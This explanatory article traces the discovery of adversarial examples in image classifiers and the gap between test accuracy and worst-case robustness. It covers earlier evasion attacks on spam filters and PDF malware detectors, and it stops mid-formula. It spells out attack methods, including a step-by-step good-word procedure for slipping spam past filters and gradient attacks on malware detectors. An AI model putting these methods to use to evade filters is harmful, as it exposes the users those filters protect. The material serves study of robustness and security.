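# The Discovery of Adversarial Examples and the Limits of Test Accuracy

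## What test accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. In most research, it is a slightly changed version of an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph whose pixel values have shifted by amounts too small to see. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported such inputs for image classifiers that had excellent scores on test images.

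A good test score is the usual evidence that a machine-learning system works, so the finding drew interest well beyond image recognition. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter listed three reasons to worry about it: security, safety and alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. If a system can score nearly perfectly and still have failures almost everywhere, perhaps no test can certify a property like alignment. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what a test score measures.

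### Classifiers, training and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image), which researchers often rescale to run from 0 for black to 1 for white. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers, and a classifier labels it as one of ten digits. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network that took in 150,528 numbers and chose among 1,000 labels.

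The rule that connects the numbers to the label is learned rather than written by hand. The designer picks a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (60 million in the 2012 network), and a training procedure finds values for them using a training set, a collection of inputs that people have already labelled. A loss function assigns each example a penalty, which is small if the model gives the correct label a high probability and large if that probability is low.

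The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If a parameter's slope is 3, raising it by 0.001 adds about 0.003 to the loss, so training should lower it. Training computes these slopes on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter one small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Krizhevsky et al.'s 2012 network was trained on batches of 128 examples, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

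An attacker can apply the same calculus to the input by holding the parameters fixed, computing the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and changing the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. The model then does worse on the altered picture. Nearly every attack in the later literature is a version of this method.

### The held-out test

High accuracy on the training set proves very little, because a program that stored every training image with its label would score 100% there and be useless on a new image. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples, the test set, out of training. Test accuracy is the share of these that the model labels correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. In his account, researchers can do anything with the training set,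 but they rank models by their accuracy on the test set.

Using test accuracy to predict performance on future inputs requires an assumption. The standard one is that training, test and future inputs all come independently from the same probability distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". According to *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, if the distribution may shift, one can conclude nothing about future performance without some further assumption. Such shifts are fairly common. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) give the example of a system that does well on carefully curated photographs and badly on casual ones from mobile phones.

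Grant the assumption, though, and there is a definite quantity for the test to estimate. Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label. The ordinary risk is

R(f) = E[ 1( f(x) ≠ y ) ]

The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how likely each is to occur. Ordinary risk is thus the long-run error rate, and test accuracy is an estimate of 1 − R(f).

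It is a good estimate, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 shows how good. Let r be the error rate on n independent test examples. Then for any margin t,

P( |r − R(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Lecture slides from the Czech Technical University use this inequality to calculate confidence intervals. For 10,000 test images and a 5% chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than t, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So if a classifier labels 98% of the 10,000 images correctly, we can be 95% confident that its true average accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of 98%.

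The calculation doesn't use the number of pixels or parameters. The bound holds for any classifier, even one nobody understands, which is a large part of why the method became so popular. The bound is also cautious, because it allows for the most variable case, a classifier that is wrong half the time. For a classifier with an error rate near 2%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

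The classifier must also be fixed before anyone looks at its test results. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* points out that once researchers have tried 20 classifiers on the same test set, they may be unable to rule out that at least one score is misleading. Worse, people design later classifiers after seeing how earlier ones scored. Researchers reused the famous test sets for years, so this is a fair concern about the published numbers, but it is separate from the one that adversarial examples raise. If the test set is fresh and drawn at random, and the classifier is fixed, Hoeffding's bound applies in full, but it bounds only the error in estimating an average.

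### Ordinary risk and worst-case risk

An average counts each failure in proportion to how often it comes up. Someone who expects an opponent to choose the inputs needs a different quantity. For each input x, allow any change δ up to some size ε, and count the input as a failure if even one of the changed versions gets the wrong label:

R_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ]

This is the worst-case or robust risk, and ε is the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is 1 − R_ε(f). Accuracy on unmodified inputs is called clean accuracy when it needs to be distinguished from robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave roughly this definition, with a loss instead of a count of errors, and traced formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

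Calling robust risk "worst-case" slightly overstates it, because it takes the worst nearby version of each typical input and then averages over those inputs. A classifier with a robust risk of 5% may still fail on one image in twenty even when nobody has altered the images. Leaving an input unchanged is always allowed, so robust risk can never be lower than ordinary risk. The definitions don't limit how much higher it can be.

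Hoeffding's bound would work just as well for robust risk if one could determine, for each test image, whether any allowed change causes an error. With 10,000 images, the average would again be known to within 1.4 points. But there are far too many allowed changes to try them all. Finding an error settles the matter for that image, while failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, since a better search might have succeeded. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot therefore write that testing yields a lower bound on failures when a security guarantee needs an upper bound. For the same reason, robust accuracy measured by attacks is always an upper bound on the true value for the test images.

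The definition also needs a way to measure the size of a change, and two are standard. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

In a four-pixel image with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, raising every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Raising only the first pixel, by 0.2, makes both distances 0.2. Both changes are within an L2 budget of 0.2, but only the first is within an L∞ budget of 0.1.

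The L∞ and L2 distances differ much more in large images. If each of the 150,528 values in the 2012 network's input shifts by one brightness step out of 255, which no viewer would notice, the L∞ distance is about 0.004. The L2 distance is about 1.5, more than if two of the values had switched from 0 to 1. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance it refers to. Because L2 distances grow with the size of the image, Szegedy and colleagues divided them by the square root of the number of pixels when they reported their results for digits, which gives a typical change per pixel.

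Neither distance tracks human vision especially well. A photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks the same, yet both distances from the original may be large. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, concede that the usual neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary, but argue that within a small enough distance human observers agree that every image deserves the same label. That seems right, so errors found within that distance are real errors, but a classifier that makes none there may still fail on changes that people would find just as trivial.

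### How a perfect score can coexist with failures everywhere

How far apart can ordinary and robust risk be? As far as one likes, and a toy case is enough to see it.

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label for all of them is "cat". A classifier labels them all correctly except in an interval one billionth wide around each multiple of 0.001, where it outputs "dog". The example works equally well if the task also includes dogs, with inputs between 2 and 3.

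The slivers have a combined width of one millionth, so the ordinary risk is one in a million. The classifier would make no errors on a test of 10,000 random inputs about 99% of the time. Hoeffding's bound would then correctly imply that its average accuracy is very high.

But no input is more than 0.0005 from a multiple of 0.001. With a budget of 0.0005, every input has a failure within reach, so the robust risk is 100%. An attacker who has worked out the pattern can cause a failure by rounding each number to three decimal places. Random noise of the same size hits a sliver only about once in a million tries, so testing with it would give the same false reassurance about attacks as the original test. Thinner slivers would bring the ordinary risk closer to zero but leave the robust risk at 100%.

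Szegedy and colleagues suggested something very like this to reconcile their networks' good scores with their failures. Perhaps the adversarial inputs have extremely low probability, they wrote, and yet are dense in the way that the rational numbers are: a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost never a fraction, though there are fractions as close to it as one likes. They offered this as a possible explanation and admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur. The caution was in order. The toy case proves that a high score and failures near every input are compatible, but nobody trains a classifier with slivers in it, and it is no evidence about the shape of the errors in a real network. (Later mathematical work found that in spaces with thousands of dimensions a set of errors can lie close to almost everything without any such fine scattering.)

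### Confidence in test scores by 2013

Few people in 2013 were worrying about the slivers of input space that test accuracy can miss, because scores had just improved sharply. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran an annual competition on a subset with 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. In 2012 the entry from Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. With 100,000 or more test images, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is under half a percentage point, so the random choice of test images could not account for a gap of about 11 points.

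Claims of near-human accuracy came from smaller tasks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, averaged the outputs of 35 networks and got 23 of the MNIST test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.23%. They put the human rate at about 0.2%. On a set of 12,569 images of traffic signs, their system made 68 errors, about half as many as people made. The system tended to have low confidence in its errors on the signs, and setting aside the least confident 6.67% of the images would have left one error.

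The comparison with people on ImageNet came later and was less reliable. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported an error rate of 5.1% for one trained annotator and about 12% for another. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a better result than the first annotator's, but warned that this did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

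This confidence rested on two easily confused assumptions about what happens between the test points. The first, which is roughly true, is that a change too small to see does not alter what a picture shows. The second is that a network that labels an image correctly will also label the image's near neighbours correctly. No test score directly measures this, because test images are almost never near neighbours of one another.

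The second part had some indirect support. Researchers routinely trained their networks on distorted copies of the training images. Cireşan and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled theirs, and on one set of small colour photographs random shifts alone cut the error rate from 28% to 20%. Krizhevsky and colleagues used shifted crops, mirror images and altered colours. A network that copes with such distortions might reasonably seem stable under changes nobody can see. However, the distortions were drawn at random from a short list, and in the toy case random changes miss the slivers. Szegedy and colleagues stated the assumption explicitly, noted that earlier arguments about how deep networks generalise had relied on it, and reported in the next paragraph that it was false.

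## The 2013 experiments on image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption that small changes to an image don't change the label a network gives it. They took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see.

In a Scale AI interview (*Christian Szegedy*), Szegedy said that he had found the examples in 2011 and left them unpublished for almost two years, until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. That is why the paper has a general title and begins with a different question, whether single units inside a network stand for recognisable concepts. Random combinations of units turned out to look just as meaningful as single ones. Goodfellow writes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018)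 that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, and that Battista Biggio and colleagues, who worked on evading security filters, had published a similar attack earlier in 2013.

### The optimisation problem

Let x be an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, f the classifier, and l a wrong label that the searcher picks in advance. The problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

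Here r is a list of changes, one per pixel value, and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 size. The network must label the changed image l, and no pixel may become darker than black or brighter than white. Adding the solution r to x gives the closest image to x that the network labels l.

Solving this directly is hard, because a label doesn't change gradually. A slightly different r nearly always leaves the label as it was, so the searcher has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss, which does change gradually:

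minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is now measured against the wrong label, so lowering it makes the network more confident in that label. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image.

1. Pick an image, a wrong label and a value of c.
2. Minimise the sum with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves, and so takes better steps than one that only heads downhill. The "box-constrained" version keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
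3. Check whether the network now outputs l.
4. If it does, raise c and look for a smaller change. If it doesn't, lower c and allow a larger one. Keep the smallest change that works.

The paper's wording of the last step is confusing because it describes finding the minimum c, and a small c puts little penalty on large changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the step as a search for the c that gives the closest adversarial example, which must be the intended meaning.

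If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the method would find the closest adversarial image exactly. But a neural network's loss has many dips, and L-BFGS may settle in one that is not the lowest. The true closest adversarial image can't be further away than the one the search found, so the published distances may overstate the networks' robustness but can't understate it. The method also needs gradients, so it assumes full access to the network's parameters.

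### Ostriches and digits

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on three families of network. The first was a set of small digit classifiers, and the second was AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network. The third was QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and was trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. The researchers attached a car detector to it. They report that they found a close adversarial image for every sample in all three families.

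"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows photographs of various subjects that AlexNet labelled correctly, together with altered versions that it labelled "ostrich". The researchers chose the photographs at random and discarded none. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If this is a root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, as it was for the digits, it is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 1.7 brightness steps out of 255.

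The sample of 64 images was small but random. If the search succeeded on all 64, one can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 95% of such images. The fixed target also matters, because making AlexNet classify nearly any image as an ostrich is much more surprising than making it mistake one breed of dog for a similar one. Some confusion between similar breeds would be expected from a network whose first guess was wrong on 37.5% of test images in the results that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported.

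The digit experiments are more systematic. The researchers trained six classifiers on MNIST. Three were linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and compare the sums. Two were neural networks with two hidden layers of units between the pixels and the label. The last put a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Weight decay, which appears in the table, is a penalty on large weights used to prevent overfitting.

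| Digit classifier | Error on training images | Error on test images | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, very heavy weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

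The 0% in the last column is accuracy on altered training images, not test images. This makes the result stronger for the two networks with hidden layers, which had labelled all of those images correctly before the change. The search continues until the label is wrong, so with no limit on the distortion it could reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%, if only by turning each digit into another. The finding is therefore how little distortion was needed, an average of 0.058, or an L2 distance of about 1.6, for the network with 1.64% test error.

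Test error was also a poor guide to how much an image had to be changed to fool a model. The network with 100-unit layers made fewer than a quarter as many test errors as the lightly regularised linear classifier, yet slightly smaller changes could fool it. The classifier with the highest test error required the largest changes. Six models are too few to establish a general rule.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) complained that people often took the 2013 results as evidence of a flaw particular to deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem. The linear rows in the table support their point, at least for digits.

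### Random noise of the same size and larger

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether any change as large as the adversarial ones would cause errors by adding Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. At a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the average adversarial distortion for either network with two hidden layers, both networks still had a 0% error rate on training images. At 0.3, the error rates were 5% and 4.3%.

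"Intriguing properties of neural networks" includes images of digits with added noise of standard deviation 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read these digits, yet the classifier labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a seventeenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The direction of a change matters much more than its size. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, written for a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, Cosma Shalizi (2014) concluded that something about the structure of the adversarial noise must explain its effect. The likely reason is that random changes to 784 pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on the loss, while the optimiser chooses all 784 changes so that their effects add up.

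As in the toy case, anyone who had tested the digit networks with slight random noise would have concluded that small changes were harmless.

### Transfer between networks

To find out whether adversarial examples were accidents of one network's training, Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples they had made for each digit classifier on the other five.

The adversarial examples transferred between some pairs of models but not others. The network with 100-unit layers mislabelled 20.3% of the examples made for the network with 200-unit layers, and the 200-unit network mislabelled 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 had caused no errors in either network. The linear classifier with very heavy weight decay, for example, showed no transfer from the 100-unit network: it mislabelled 21.1% of the examples made for that network, but it already mislabelled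 21.2% of the unaltered images.

All six classifiers had also learned from the same 60,000 digits, so they might have picked up the same accidental patterns. To rule this out, the researchers split the training set in half and trained a separate network on each half. The two networks, A and B, each had two hidden layers of 100 units. The researchers then altered the test images, which neither network had seen, until A mislabelled every one. The average distortion was 0.062.

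B mislabelled 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% when the images had random noise of about the same size and 2.1% when they were unchanged. The researchers then enlarged the changes to an average of 0.1 without altering their direction. B mislabelled 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A mislabelled 8.2% of the examples made for B before enlargement and 27% after.

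This counts against overfitting as the explanation, at least in its simple form. A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples, such as a stray mark that appears on several of the sevens. If A failed because it had learned such features from its half of the data, then B, which was not trained on that half, should have misclassified A's adversarial examples no more often than images with random noise. Instead, B misclassified the enlarged adversarial examples about 16 times as often as the noisy images.

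The enlarged changes provide most of the evidence. The smaller changes are weaker evidence because about 94% of them did not fool B, and the paper gives no error bars or repeated training runs for the gap between 5.9% and 2.4%.

A and B still shared a design and training procedure, and their training images came from the same collection. Goodfellow illustrates why this matters with two simple linear models trained on different subsets of threes and sevens. They learn similar weights, so similar changes fool both. The researchers also tested a network with a different design, which had layers of 123 and 456 units and was trained on A's half of the data. B mislabelled 22% of the enlarged examples made for this network, about half its rate on those made for A. A shared design thus seems to account for only part of the transfer. All these figures come from small digit networks, and the paper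 has no comparable measurements for AlexNet.

Training on adversarial examples might help if the failures are systematic. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and mixed them into the training data. A network with two 100-unit layers trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw an improvement only when they also generated adversarial versions of the inner layers' outputs.

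However, this gain was in ordinary test accuracy, and "Intriguing properties of neural networks" did not report whether the retrained network was harder to attack. Shalizi wondered whether the training had merely moved the adversarial examples elsewhere. The method was also slow, since every example needed its own L-BFGS search. A year later, the fast gradient sign method removed that obstacle by using only one gradient calculation per example.

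### How far a network can amplify a small change

For a small change in the input to alter the label, the network must turn it into a comparatively large change in the output. Szegedy and colleagues asked how much amplification AlexNet's parameters allowed. Their measure was the Lipschitz constant of a function φ, the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ for every x and r

If L is 3, the output can't move more than three times as far as the input. Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output as its input, so multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the whole network. Most of AlexNet's layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add a constant and set negative results to zero. The last two steps can't push two points further apart, so only the matrix can amplify a change. The layer's bound is the largest factor by which its matrix can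 stretch any vector (its largest singular value).

For the five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. For the three fully connected layers after them they were 3.12, 4 and 4. The product is

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000

AlexNet also has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. The 2013 analysis assumed that these layers never amplify a change, but Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, show that they can when the windows overlap, because one value may then be the largest in several windows at once. With windows of 3 × 3 values that move two places at a time, as in AlexNet, a layer can amplify a change by a factor of up to 2. Three such layers would raise the product to about 6.3 million, not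 counting the network's normalisation layers.

The figure of 793,000 is an upper bound, and the actual amplification may be far lower, so it does not by itself explain the ostrich misclassifications. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4. Yet the two layers together multiply both numbers by 0.2, so every change shrinks. The amplification would reach the bound only if the direction that each layer stretches most were also the direction that the next layer stretches most.

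That assumption fails badly in AlexNet. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) calculated a product bound of 2,510 for the convolutional layers of another trained copy. They then measured the greatest amplification of very small changes around each of 500 ImageNet photographs, and the highest value was 1.44.

A small bound, by contrast, would settle the matter. Let δ be the gap between the network's highest and second-highest output scores for an image. Avant and Morgansen prove that no change of L2 size ε can alter the label if

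εL < δ/√2

If the gap were 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, and L were 2, no change smaller than about 3.5 could alter the label. The ostrich changes, with an L2 size of about 2.5 on the assumption made above, could not alter the label of such an image. With L at 793,000, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than about 0.000009, which makes it useless. The gap matters as much as L, because dividing all the output scores by 1,000 would make both a thousand times smaller without changing any labels.

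Szegedy and colleagues stated that small bounds guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, but large bounds do not necessarily mean that there are any. They suggested penalising large bounds during training, and acknowledged that their analysis did not explain why the examples transfer. Shalizi found the analysis unpersuasive even as an account of the instability, because a Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, while the puzzle concerns inputs near particular images. Measurements by Zou, Balan and Singh support his objection. The bounds show little more than that AlexNet's parameters did not rule out the misclassification of images as ostriches.

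### The puzzle about generalisation

In their closing discussion, Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well can be confused by images that look just like ordinary ones. They tentatively answered that the failures are rare but dense, like the rational numbers. Elsewhere in the paper they called them low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

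In Shalizi's reading group, Martin Azizyan noted that a countable dense set of adversarial examples would leave the risk unchanged. Shalizi agreed, but doubted that anyone could prove such a set exists.

The paper's own Lipschitz analysis shows why no one can prove that these networks' adversarial images are literally dense, as the rational numbers are. If a network has a finite Lipschitz constant and scores one label strictly highest for an image, it gives that label to every image within some distance, even if the largest distance anyone can prove is 0.000009. Failures therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to such an image when it is classified correctly. For the same reason, an adversarial image with a clear highest score has a small zone of other adversarial images around it, whereas a rational number has irrational numbers at every distance. The comparison with rational numbers can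 only mean that failures are rare and that one lies a short way from nearly every image.

The experiments support that looser form of the claim fairly well. The search found a failure near each image, and the noise control suggests that failures take up very little of the space around an image. The support is weaker for AlexNet, because the paper reports the noise control only for digits. The search also could not show whether the failures form scattered pockets or a few broad regions, because L-BFGS stops at a wrong label without checking how many images around its path are labelled correctly. Later experiments and theorems took up that question. The search also gives no estimate of how often a camera would produce such an image in ordinary use.

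## Earlier attacks on spam and malware filters

Spam filters receive messages that people have written specifically to fool them, whereas a camera may almost never produce an adversarial image by accident. By the time Szegedy and colleagues published their results, security researchers had been studying attacks on filters for about a decade and already knew that a filter's test score is a poor guide to how it will do against someone trying to get past it.

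### Defeating linear spam filters

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were linear. Such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Naive Bayes, the most popular type, gets its weights by counting words in old mail. The weight of a word is

log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam therefore has a weight of about −2.3, using natural logarithms.

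Anyone who knows the filter's weights can evade it with simple arithmetic. Biggio's keynote talk *Wild Patterns* (2025) gives the example of a stock tip that scores +6 against a threshold of 0. Misspelling "start" and "bang" as "st4rt" and "b4ng" lowers the score by 3, because the filter has no weights for the misspelt words. Adding the word "campus", which has a weight of −4, brings the total to −1. The message gets through, and readers can still understand it.

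In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which every change to a message reduces the spammer's utility. They used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

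Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best strategy. It checks whether each message could be a more obvious piece of spam that a spammer has disguised. This filter missed only 93 of the padded messages. However, it was given the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still ordinary naive Bayes. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached an equilibrium, because words that had stopped disguising spam in one round worked again in a later one.

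Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers don't know a filter's weights. Their attacker can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones get through. They proved that if the filter is linear and checks which words are present, this attacker can get a spam message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of words.

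A companion paper by Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describes a simpler procedure for finding useful words:

1. Take one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks.
2. Turn the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie just on either side of the threshold.
3. Add a dictionary word to the version that is barely blocked. If the filter now accepts it, the word is a "good" one. Repeat with other words.

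A longer version of the procedure finds the words with the strongest effect. Lowd and Meek tried both versions on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy. Both are linear, but maximum entropy chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. On ordinary test messages, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. The table shows the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

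| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages, best word list | 112 words | 149 words |
| Any good words | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262 test messages) |
| Strongest good words | 29 words (61,982 test messages) | 9 words (68,987 test messages) |

The filter with the better test score was much easier to defeat than naive Bayes once the attacker could send test messages, because some of its weights were very large. Its most negative feature supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Without test messages, naive Bayes was easier to defeat, so calling either filter more secure makes little sense without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

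Testing a spam filter with random changes was as misleading as testing the digit networks with random noise. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to the filter, probably because so many spammers were already doing it.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less spam when the spammer added up to 100 good words to each message, and retraining on padded messages restored its performance. But the experiment used the same word lists before and after retraining, so it did not test the filter against a spammer who looks for new words.

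### Image spam and the arms race

The i.i.d. assumption fails in these cases because attackers respond to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that learning algorithms assume the process producing the data doesn't depend on what the algorithm's user does, but spammers write their messages in response to the filter. Merely allowing for gradual change in the data doesn't solve the problem, since the change depends on the classifier.

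In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues gave the first broad classification of attacks on machine learning systems. They distinguished attackers who corrupt the training data from those who look for inputs that the finished system gets wrong. Adversarial examples belong to the second group. Barreno and colleagues also considered how to measure security, mainly against corrupted training data. They wrote that measuring performance under one type of attack would be simple but would lead to an arms race, as attackers devised types that the evaluation had left out.

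A similar arms race was already under way in email. Around 2005, spammers began putting their messages in attached images, which text filters could not read. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) quoted figures from the security company IronPort that put image spam at 1% of all spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later. Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) put the share at 30–40% by the end of 2006. These industry estimates may not be comparable, but the increase was clearly fast.

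Filter developers first stored signatures of known spam images. Spammers added random noise, which made almost every image unique. Developers then turned to optical character recognition, software that reads text in pictures. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) proposed passing the extracted words to an ordinary text classifier. Spammers responded by obscuring the words.

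Edge (2006), writing for the Linux news site LWN, noted that new spam avoided the rules of SpamAssassin, a free filter, and inferred that spammers were testing their messages on it before sending them. If so, they were using the method that Lowd and Meek had analysed a year earlier. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in their survey, *Wild Patterns*, that the obscured images came to resemble CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Developers then trained classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam later declined, but spammers kept finding other tricks.

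### Gradient attacks on malware detectors

By 2010 researchers knew that linear filters were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published in 2013. It used a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, and it allowed that boundary to curve. The strongest attack its designers could think of fooled it on only 0.025% of malicious files but succeeded 50% of the time against a linear classifier. The designers concluded that the detector must be robust because it was nonlinear.

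Biggio and Roli say that this was a mistake, because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Later in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov joined Biggio, Corona and colleagues, whose *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* presented a stronger attack. Let g(x) be the classifier's score for a file x, with positive scores meaning "malicious", and let x⁰ be the original malicious file. The attacker's problem is to

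minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attack computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input, takes a small step that lowers the score, moves back to the edge of the budget if the step went outside it, and repeats until the score stops improving.

Biggio and colleagues fixed the size of the change and made the classifier as wrong as possible, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Biggio and colleagues preferred their approach because a defender who adjusts the threshold slightly can stop a file that barely crosses it.

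They tested the attack on 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. They split these at random, five times, into 500 files for training and 500 for testing. The classifiers' input was the counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in each file. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. They varied the limit on the total number of added keywords from 0, which is an ordinary test, to 50.

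Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. This setting is coarse, because each test set had about 250 harmless files and 0.5% of that is only one or two. The attack almost always got malicious files past the linear classifier after adding 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most useful keyword, usually one called "/Linearized", until it reached a cap of 100. The support vector machine with a curved boundary was somewhat harder to evade.

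Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust than either, but this was an illusion. The output of such a network is

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

where h is a weighted sum of the hidden units. (The scale here runs from 0 to 1, so the threshold is no longer 0.) The slope of g with respect to any keyword count contains the factor g(1 − g). That factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but about 0.001 when g is 0.999. When the network is nearly certain that a file is malicious, adding a keyword hardly changes the score. For most malicious files the attack therefore stopped after a few steps, although there were files that the network would have accepted within the budget.

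To get past the flat regions, Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that the attack minimises:

g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k( (x − xᵢ)/h )

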